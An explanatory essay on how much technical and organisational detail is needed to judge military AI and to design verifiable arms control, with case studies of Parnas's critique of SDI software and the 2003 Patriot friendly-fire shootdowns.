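# How the technical and organisational details of military AI bear on its risks and on arms control

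## Military AI and the question of what must be known before judging it

Military AI is software that armed forces use to perceive, predict, recommend or act. Some of it is trained on data, such as the image recognisers in drones, and some follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, as a good deal of air-defence software does. The term covers systems with little in common, from programs that help schedule aircraft repairs to weapons that pick their own targets. People disagree about how much they need to know about a particular system before judging its risks. This disagreement also matters for arms control, because an agreement has to define what it limits and someone has to be able to tell whether states are complying.

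### Four systems and two kinds of detail

*Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey by engineers and philosophers based mostly in Hamburg (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), includes four systems that show the range of military AI. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, performs data fusion. It combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and trained models then find and track objects such as vehicles. Lavender, an Israel Defense Forces system, recommends targets by scoring people on signs such as calling patterns and frequent changes of address, then ranking them by how likely they are to pose a threat. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a terminal guidance module, which steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight even if jamming has cut the link to the pilot. The US Air Force's PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant) is a logistics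 system that analyses maintenance data to predict faults.

MetaConstellation, Lavender and PANDA are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions to people who then decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone module is a borderline case because it may take over only when the link fails. Wood and colleagues doubt that "autonomous" is the right word for many such drones.

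Two kinds of detail might bear on a judgement of military AI. Technical details are properties of the system itself, such as its sensors, training data, error rates, operating modes and logs. Organisational details are properties of the people and rules around it, such as training, staffing, review steps, authority and tempo.

| Use | Technical features that could matter | Organisational features that could matter |
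| --- | --- | --- |
| Data fusion | Which sensors feed the system; how often it misses a vehicle | Who sets the alerts; whether analysts have time to check the raw images |
| Target recommendation | Which data raise a person's score; the rate of false matches | Who approves a strike; how many cases one officer reviews in an hour |
| Terminal guidance | What images the developers used for training; what the drone does if it loses the target | Who may switch the function on, and over what ground |
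| Logistics | Whether the training data include aircraft that crashed | Who may overrule the schedule |

One reason to examine both technical and organisational details is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. A laboratory error rate does not measure how many of the errors a tired officer will catch. Some details are also both technical and organisational. The score at which a program flags a person is a number in the software, but a commander may choose it and may change it during a war.

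### Limits, checks and reassurance

Arms control consists of agreed limits among states on developing, testing, holding or using weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on how developers can make claims that others can check, treats it as a special case of regulation in which no outside party can force compliance, so states rely on reciprocity. Reciprocity is harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology, or when one state's cheating gives others a reason to cheat. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its expiry left the two countries' strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century (UN Secretary-General Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration*, 2026).

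Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. In nuclear arms control, much of that evidence is physical. Satellites photograph sites, and experts check measurements against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable method detects harmful behaviour before it happens, and where attempts to read the inner workings of neural networks do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. The contrast is sharper for rules about how software behaves than for rules about things an inspector can count. A limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would fall in between, because inspectors could see the machines that perform the operations but not the operations themselves.

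Verification is difficult even where there is physical evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that inspectors in both fields would have to cover companies as well as governments and take stock of dual-use items across a whole country, without exposing sensitive information. It also predicts that states will be less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they give AI security a low priority. Two properties of a technology affect how burdensome the checks are. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military or banned use from a civilian or permitted one. Integration is how deeply the technology reaches into a state's armed forces and civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a closer look reveals more of the host state's secrets when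 integration is high.

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, data exchanges and hotlines, lower the risk that one state misreads another without limiting either state's weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the practice through the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary notification and observation of major military activities. Later European agreements added on-site inspections, so these measures can include verification.

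The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) has suggested standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, sees confidence-building measures as a way forward while talks on global rules are deadlocked. Puscas reports that some states insist these measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others regard them as a goal in their own right. Nuclear diplomacy offers a current example of dialogue without agreed limits. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

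### The specificity argument

The specificity argument is the claim that people can judge risks only for particular systems in particular uses, so they must know the details first. Wood and colleagues make the case by going through the systems a modern military uses, from the front line to the back office, and showing that what could go wrong varies greatly between them. Facial recognition of the kind Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine raises familiar worries about false matches and ethnic bias. Software from the company Primer translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, so people's appearance hardly matters, but it could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Maintenance software may have been trained on data that omit the worst failures, because an aircraft's data are often lost when it crashes.

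Even a single technology can pose different risks depending on its task. GAMECHANGER, an application built on a language model, helps Pentagon staff search policy documents, and Wood and colleagues see few dangers in it because it mostly retrieves text. But a language model that rewrites policy could replace a legal term with a near-synonym that means something else in law, and someone could then act illegally on the result. Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one type of system will often not apply to another, and they warn that regulation aimed at all AI could prove unworkable. They recommend that researchers and officials avoid the word "AI" where they can and name the system they mean.

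The survey supports the point about criticisms well. It gives less support to the idea that judgement has to wait for details, partly because it proceeds without some of them itself. It sets aside the context of use for reasons of length, although it says that context usually matters far more than the system does for whether a use is permissible. It also acknowledges that many military systems are classified and that discussing them required educated guesswork.

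Wood and colleagues base some of their firmest verdicts on general knowledge. The German company IntraFind sells a document assistant to the Bundeswehr and says that it cannot fabricate answers because it draws on validated internal data. Wood and colleagues call this claim almost certainly false because all language models generate probable text, whether or not it is true, but they cite no test of the product itself.

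Technical details can also mislead. The image recogniser in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues convert this into film, about nine and a quarter hours at 24 frames a second or 3.7 hours at 60, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The conversion is a poor guide because consecutive film frames are nearly identical, and the same number of varied still pictures can teach a model much more. Wood and colleagues grant that the developers probably chose the frames with care. It would help to know the missile's error rate on vehicles, weather and camouflage that were absent from its training, which cannot be worked out from the frame count.

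According to a footnote in the paper, an intelligence tool and a target-recommending tool can make the same mistakes equally often. They differ in danger because people use their output differently, which is an organisational detail rather than a technical one.

### Lindsay's argument from institutions

Jon Lindsay, who teaches international affairs and cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that AI's military performance depends almost entirely on organisations. He starts from the economics of machine learning, which lowers the cost of prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. This makes the things prediction depends on more valuable, namely good data and judgement about which outcomes are worth having. Both rest on institutions, meaning shared standards, stable procedures and some agreement about goals. Peaceful commerce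 provides these, but war tends to remove them because enemies deceive and change their methods, each war differs from the last, and factions on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. AI's commercial success is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in combat.

Lindsay checks this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks suited to machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, plentiful examples, clear feedback and a problem that does not change quickly. He finds that war complicates all eight, although he thinks armies can often meet the one about tolerating errors. He also draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who objected in the 1980s that nobody could test missile-defence software under realistic conditions before it had to work. Lindsay predicts that automation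 will do best where military work is most bureaucratic, in logistics, personnel and administration. He also expects it to make armies depend more on people, because they will have to maintain the data and settle disputes.

Lindsay also doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category. But the details he asks for concern workflows, the links between tasks and organisations, and the handling of data. In a later paper, *The More Dismal Science* (2024), he argues that even if everyone knew the technical inputs, they would not settle the strategic question. AI can change each side's military power, costs of fighting, demands and uncertainty, and these changes can have opposing effects.

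Some of his remarks on capability are now out of date. In 2023 he said machine learning was bad at long chains of reasoning that draw on broad background knowledge, but current language models do this well enough to prove new theorems and carry out long software projects. They also act on their own conclusions, so AI's part in a decision is no longer confined to prediction. He described artificial general intelligence as "still just science fiction", but leading laboratories now pursue it as a practical goal. He also joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away. However, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman notes in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* that Ukrainian technologists confirmed in October 2023 that AI-enabled drones were identifying and targeting 64 types of Russian military object without a human operator.

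Lindsay's claim that judgement is "a consummately human task" is only partly out of date. Models can now weigh options and recommend one. But Lindsay cares most about judgements of what is worth killing and dying for, and better models do not settle who has the authority to make them. His institutional argument also still holds, though in a weaker form. A model that reasons well can do more with scarce data, but it cannot supply facts that an enemy has hidden or make a divided government agree on its war aims.

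### The precautionary argument

According to the precautionary argument, states have good reason to limit military AI before anyone knows the details, because waiting is harmful or because the ignorance is itself a danger. The strongest version starts from secrecy. Suchman points out that neither the US Defense Department nor allied militaries publish what outsiders would need to assess their software for threat prediction and targeting. This is unlikely to change because, as Lindsay notes in another context, a capability that depends on surprise loses much of its value once the enemy can prepare for it. States that wait for the details may therefore wait indefinitely.

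Meanwhile, states are deploying military AI as diplomatic cooperation on it weakens. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems, using public information from 2019 to 2024, and marks 14 of them as deployed. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that 35 countries endorsed the closing document of the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, down from about sixty at each of the two earlier summits. The United States and China did not endorse it. Horowitz and Kahn write that states are fielding these systems under a patchwork of policies, if they have any.

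The argument's last step is that rules are harder to make once armed forces have the systems. By then an army has spent the money, trained its soldiers and built its plans around the new equipment, and it fears that a rival will not give up the same systems. This step has the least evidence behind it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that policymakers may resist regulating alone for fear of losing an advantage, and an agreement is harder to maintain when more actors have the technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy missiles they had already deployed, so rules are still possible after deployment, even if they are harder to make.

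Ignorance may also cause harm directly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments unable to tell what AI weapons will achieve may overestimate them for fear of falling behind, and that their spending then prompts rivals to spend. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, so the lack of knowledge is itself the reason for the ban.

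The precautionary argument lacks a defined scope. Armies also keep the workings of maintenance software such as PANDA secret and install it without waiting for a treaty, but hardly anyone wants to ban it. Horowitz and Kahn worry that policy could lose touch with the technical realities of the systems it is supposed to govern. Deciding which systems the precaution covers takes some technical knowledge, though perhaps not very much.

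### A test based on behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include AI researchers and a specialist in military strategy, offer such a boundary. They want regulation to rest on the technical behaviour of systems instead of labels such as "fully autonomous" or "human in the loop". A system would need extra oversight if it met two criteria together:

- Machine learning is necessary for the system to function, and brings risks specific to such methods, for instance a loss of accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings.
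- At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human supervises it.

Lavender is on their list. A drone whose terminal guidance depends on a trained image recogniser would also qualify, but PANDA would not. MetaConstellation is harder to place because its status seems to depend after all on how an organisation uses it. It would seem to meet the test when its output informs decisions about strikes, but not when analysts only use it to track shipping.

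Applying the test requires fairly little secret information, since an outsider can often learn that a weapon relies on a neural network without learning how often the network errs. The finer details matter at the next stage, when the system has to pass task-specific benchmarks and trials in conditions unlike its training data, and then be monitored in service. These checks should catch failures such as a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The position thus lies between the specificity and precautionary arguments. However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues would not wait for tests before banning AI from nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, or banning "AI generals", systems that give battlefield orders to human soldiers.

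The test has weak points. It leaves out hand-written software on the grounds that older weapons such as Israel's radar-seeking Harpy behave predictably. That may be true of a simple tracking function, but a large program with many interacting rules can surprise its operators too. The proposal is also vague about trust between governments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that states could set common standards without disclosing sensitive details, because each would run the tests with its own personnel. This protects secrets, but other governments would have to take the tester's word for the results. The researchers also say that a voluntary international consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but they don't explain how it would do so without seeing the details.

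### Four tasks that need different knowledge

People disagree partly because "judging military AI" can mean at least four things: estimating one system's risk, explaining an accident, judging a whole class of systems, and writing a rule that inspectors can check. Each may need different knowledge. For example, a person can believe both that nobody outside the Israeli military knows how often Lavender errs and that states should already be negotiating limits on similar software.

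The specificity argument is strongest for estimating the risk of one system, which requires error rates from realistic conditions and knowledge of how operators treat the output. Explaining an accident requires details of a single event, including the logs, the system's mode, what the crew saw and what their orders were. An investigator may be able to explain it without knowing how reliable the system is in general.

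A judgement about a whole class of weapons depends on what those weapons have in common. If all weapons that use trained image recognition lose accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, the details of one missile may add little to that judgement.

To write a rule that inspectors can check, drafters need to know what inspectors could observe and how much those observations would reveal. Even a sensible rule can be difficult to check. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for review after updates to a model, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that it does not define how substantial an update must be before the system needs fresh validation. A cruder rule, such as a limit on the number of launchers, may work even when states know very little about what is inside each other's launchers.

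## Judging the Strategic Defense Initiative's software before it was designed

In 1985 David Parnas, the computer scientist whose objection Lindsay later took up, estimated the risk of a particular system before it had a design, although details seem most necessary for this kind of estimate. He concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software of a planned American missile defence, and he resigned from a government panel over it.

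The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called "Star Wars", began after President Reagan asked scientists in March 1983 for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research.

### What the software had to do

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes three stages at which a defender can try to stop a long-range missile. For the first few minutes, the rocket's hot exhaust makes it easy to find. The missile then releases a carrier that sends out about ten warheads, and perhaps many decoys, which travel through space on separate paths for 20 to 30 minutes. When these objects re-enter the atmosphere, the air slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, but the defender may have only 40 seconds left. SDI's planners wanted sensors and weapons for each stage, many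 of them on satellites.

The battle-management software coordinating the system would have had to detect an attack, predict where the missiles would land, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check whether each shot had hit. Adams's 1990 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, puts the expected load at thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys within about half an hour. That would have left people little time to intervene.

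### Parnas's argument

Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization invited him onto its computing panel in May 1985 at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June, after one meeting. He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, still advised the Navy and had no general objection to weapons work. Mohr (1985) reported in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that work on a design for the defence had only begun.

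Parnas gave his reasons in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). They start from the fact that software is harder to test than the products of older kinds of engineering. Engineers can test a bridge with a few loads and work out the rest, because a slightly heavier load bends it only slightly more. But a small change in input can make a program follow an entirely different path, and there are far too many paths to try. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, cites a calculation that testing every sum of two eight-digit numbers on a pocket calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

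All large programs have this problem, but Parnas listed six features that made SDI worse, beginning with its targets. Programmers have to make assumptions about a target when they decide how the software will recognise it, how often to sample the sensors and how to filter out noise. But the Soviet Union would build its warheads and decoys in secret and could change them on the day of battle. Parnas therefore expected "subtle but fatal errors".

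The enemy would also attack the defence itself, so nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would still be working. Engineers can build programs that keep running when parts fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which held for SDI: past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

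No one could test SDI realistically beforehand either, because that would have required a mass attack. Even small changes to a military aircraft's software go through flight tests that come close to combat, and errors still turn up in battle.

Programmers would also have no time to repair the software during a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. In Parnas's experience, software becomes reliable only as people correct it in use. For example, the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

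The next-to-last premise is that the software would have to meet strict deadlines, but engineers could not calculate a worst case and plan for it because the amount of computation would depend on what the enemy launched. The last is that the program would be larger than any before it and would have to join many sensors and weapons that separate teams kept modifying.

Parnas could know all of this before the system was designed, without knowing which algorithms the programmers would choose or how many satellites there would be. A missile's flight time, the enemy's secrecy and the impossibility of rehearsing a nuclear war all follow from the mission. The premises about damaged networks and size assume that many computers would link many sensors and weapons, but any defence on that scale would have needed such a network.

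He concluded only that nobody could have good grounds for believing beforehand that the software would work, not that it would fail.

Parnas also considered several possible remedies. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write a specification they trusted for a battle against unknown weapons. That objection still holds. His remark that specialists considered 500 lines a large program to verify is out of date, because researchers have since proved whole operating-system kernels correct. He expected little from artificial intelligence, which in 1985 often meant rules of thumb copied from human experts, because he doubted that any expert could tell warheads from decoys in flight. A model that learns from data would need recordings of the real decoys instead of an expert.

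### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. It judged that the computers and software were within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years. But it agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that only a war could test the whole system, and that neither artificial intelligence nor program proofs would be enough by themselves. It also thought that most of the designs it had seen from contractors would fail, because they demanded too much of the software and nobody could test them adequately.

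The Eastport Study Group proposed a different architecture, in which small groups of satellites would find and shoot at missiles largely on their own, while a chain of command kept control over permission to fire. Its simulations suggested that weapons choosing their targets independently in the first minutes would need only about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The looser coordination would let engineers test one group at a time and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with America's nuclear missiles. Nobody can rehearse a full nuclear strike either, but if a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of a large salvo to do the same, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

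This is a serious argument that confidence need not be low even though nobody can test the whole system. But it depends on the battle groups failing independently. Adams reports that Parnas told a Senate subcommittee the same month that redundancy protects against independent component failures but does not cure design flaws. He was speaking about redundancy in general, but the point applies to battle groups too.

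Suppose that each of 100 groups has a 10 percent chance of failing in a war. If the failures are independent, about ten groups will fail, and the chance of losing 90 or more is practically zero. If instead all 100 run the same program, a 10 percent chance that the enemy has a decoy that defeats it means a 10 percent chance of losing every group at once. A single group is equally likely to fail in both cases, so tests of single groups cannot show which case applies.

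As a partial answer, the panel said that several companies could build the groups with different software. This would help against coding mistakes, but not against a wrong belief about Soviet decoys that every company had taken from the same intelligence estimate. The system would also still need some coordination to prevent too many warheads from converging on one area. It would have to project the warheads' paths and set priorities among them in mid-flight, and the panel conceded that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test this part.

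Supporters of SDI kept using the argument. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* accused critics of assuming a single software package in a ground-based command centre. Parnas did not assume this, since his premises describe a network of computers.

In another reply, Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T Bell Laboratories cited the American telephone network as a working system of comparable complexity. On balance, the comparison supports Parnas, because the network became dependable through long use and correction. Adams quotes Bell engineers who told Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first connected, even after rigorous tests.

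The two sides also disagreed about how good the defence had to be. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally, which meant the country would stake its survival on the software. The Eastport panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure of success. Parnas's argument is much weaker against this goal, because a defence that might work can deter an attacker who cannot be sure it will fail. How much protection to aim for was a political choice. Two panel members, Cohen and Seitz (1986), wrote in *Star Wars Software*, their reply to Parnas and another critic, that proposing national policy was not their job.

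### What more detail changed

By 1988 SDIO had outlined a specific first-phase system, and the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed it with both Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel among its advisers. The first phase mostly left out attacks from space on warheads in mid-flight, which made the software's task easier. But the office still found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, which it defined as losing at least 90 percent of performance, the first time it was used in a real war. This was partly because the technology was new and realistic testing was difficult.

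SDIO answered that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had already deployed Minuteman missiles and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either completely. Those deployments show that governments accept such risks, but they are weak evidence about SDI's reliability, because Minuteman missiles fly independently of one another, and crews can use Aegis in exercises at sea and have its faults corrected.

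Some facts about a design could have weakened Parnas's argument. A defence that intercepted missiles only in their first minutes of flight would have depended less on recognising decoys, because a cheap decoy cannot easily imitate a large rocket's exhaust. Battle groups that shared no data, code or assumptions about the enemy would have made the Eastport inference much more reliable. Evidence of ample spare computing power would have reduced the concern about processing deadlines.

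Such details as the programming language, the length of the program and the number of errors per thousand lines would have made little difference to the judgement. In a 1987 letter that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, Parnas wrote that a low error rate "does not mean that the system will be effective". Even a program with very few errors can contain one that appears only under a mass attack.

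### How many tests would be enough

A short calculation shows how demanding a high standard of reliability is, even when realistic tests are possible. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of battles. The chance that it passes n independent, realistic tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 percent:

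(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. A hundred tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 tests if one fails.

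SDI could not have been tested even once against a realistic full-scale attack. Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, was tested by firing one or two missiles at a time at a trial installation on a Pacific range. Even thousands of tests like that would have revealed very little about how a defence would perform against thousands of missiles with decoys.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose that 10 percent of real battles involve a kind of decoy that the testers never tried. Even after 3,000 perfect tests, the system might fail in all of those battles, so its overall failure rate could be slightly above 10 percent, about a hundred times the target. More tests without the decoy would not bring that figure below 10 percent. An enemy will also look for conditions that the defender has not tested, so the share of battles fought under such conditions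 could be far above 10 percent.

Simulation does not remove this limit. Commander James Offutt of SDIO told Mohr that computer simulation would make realistic testing possible. Simulation can easily produce thousands of battles, and it is a good way to find programming errors. But the 3/n bound then applies only to simulated battles, in which the decoys behave as the designers expect. The Eastport Study Group wanted several simulators so that engineers could check one against another, but it also wanted them all to use the same models, in which case they could all share a mistake about the enemy.

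### Unfamiliar data and learned models

The same limit matters for software that learns from examples. Developers usually measure a model's error rate on examples they kept out of training but collected in the same way. If an image recogniser labels 3,000 such pictures of vehicles without a mistake, its error rate on similar pictures is probably below 1 in 1,000. The test does not show how well the recogniser will do in snow, with a new camera or against a new kind of camouflage.

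The same statistics apply to hand-written programs, but a reviewer can often find their assumptions in the code. A learned model's assumptions are harder to find because nobody wrote them down. For example, a model may have learned to recognise tanks partly by the muddy tracks around them, and it can give wrong answers with high confidence where they leave none. Retraining can fix this, but it can also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so earlier test results no longer fully apply.

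Parnas's argument applies much less, however, to many of today's systems than it did to SDI. Armies use drones with learned guidance repeatedly, so developers can study the failures and send out corrections within the same war. The argument applies more to software for rare emergencies, such as a program that has to recognise a nuclear attack, because its users may never see a real emergency before the one it has to handle.

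### How far the case reaches

The United States never built the defence that Reagan described, and the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993, so no war tested Parnas's judgement. The judgement rests on his reasoning, which holds up well against the goal he was judging. He could assess how far to trust the software before anyone had designed it because he reasoned from the conditions in which it would be used, which were already known.

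Early warnings can be much weaker when they rest on a general distrust of large programs. Herbert Lin, a research fellow at MIT, overgeneralised when he told Mohr that the basic lesson was that "no program works the first time". The Eastport Study Group noted that errors in the space shuttle's software had delayed launches, but that none had ever appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. The shuttle's engineers knew the physics of the flight in advance, and no enemy was trying to change the conditions. Distrusting all large programs would have meant rejecting the shuttle's software along with SDI's.

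## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

The US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, in 1984. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, has worked on it for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the American missile defence of the 1970s. Hawley thinks the borrowing was a mistake. Safeguard was meant to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

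In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scuds because people cannot work through the steps of a ballistic missile engagement fast enough. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came out of the war confident in automatic mode and kept using it.

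During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they did this well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

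### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning, local time, on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected the aircraft. Patriot's software classifies tracks by their flight profile and other signs, and the Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The battery's crew therefore saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

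The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected this. A ground station sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The battery sent the signal but got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

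The transponder had most likely lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found nothing wrong, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew had no reason to follow it because they did not know that theirs had failed.

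Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. The missing codes may have made little difference, though, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

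### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot struck the system's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was hostile. Nobody was hurt. The incident shows that a false track can be dangerous even when the battery does not fire.

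After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how, on 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

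The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker on the final approach and destroys its target by hitting it. No ballistic missile was present, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries.

The Defense Science Board gives a slightly different account, in which the aircraft itself was classified as a ballistic missile. The difference affects what would have prevented the accident. If Hawley is right that the original track did not correspond to a real object, better identification equipment on the F/A-18 would not have stopped the launch, because the battery was not reacting to the F/A-18. The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary says that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

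An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### Faults in the equipment and faults in its use

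Some of the causes were technical. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, which it called unsurprising because training exercises had shown the same problem for years. Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

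Other causes were organisational. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which is sensible in a heavy missile attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to false alarms. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and cut their training, much of which was rote drills.

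The broad missile criteria were both a technical and an organisational factor. They were software settings, and they were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tightening them would have required only a decision about which missiles the battery was likely to face, not a new radar.

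*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces such problems to the way armed forces buy software. Contractors settle the requirements early and hear from soldiers only at the end, when changes are expensive. One of its examples is Patriot's failure to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The system's timing drifted when it ran for too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long. The explanation fits Dhahran better than the Tornado shootdown, where the failed transponder was not part of Patriot.

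Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns. He based the warning on existing research about people and automation and on his experience with air defence. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened", though he can't have foreseen the dead transponder or the order about the launchers. Hawley says his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with a system but poor at predicting how many or when. Knowing the kind of error would have been enough to justify caution about relying on automatic mode in crowded airspace.

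Hawley and the Defense Science Board differ somewhat on the remedy. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley also wants trained people to question the system, but he doubts that anyone can watch a reliable machine for long periods and then step in at the right moment. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

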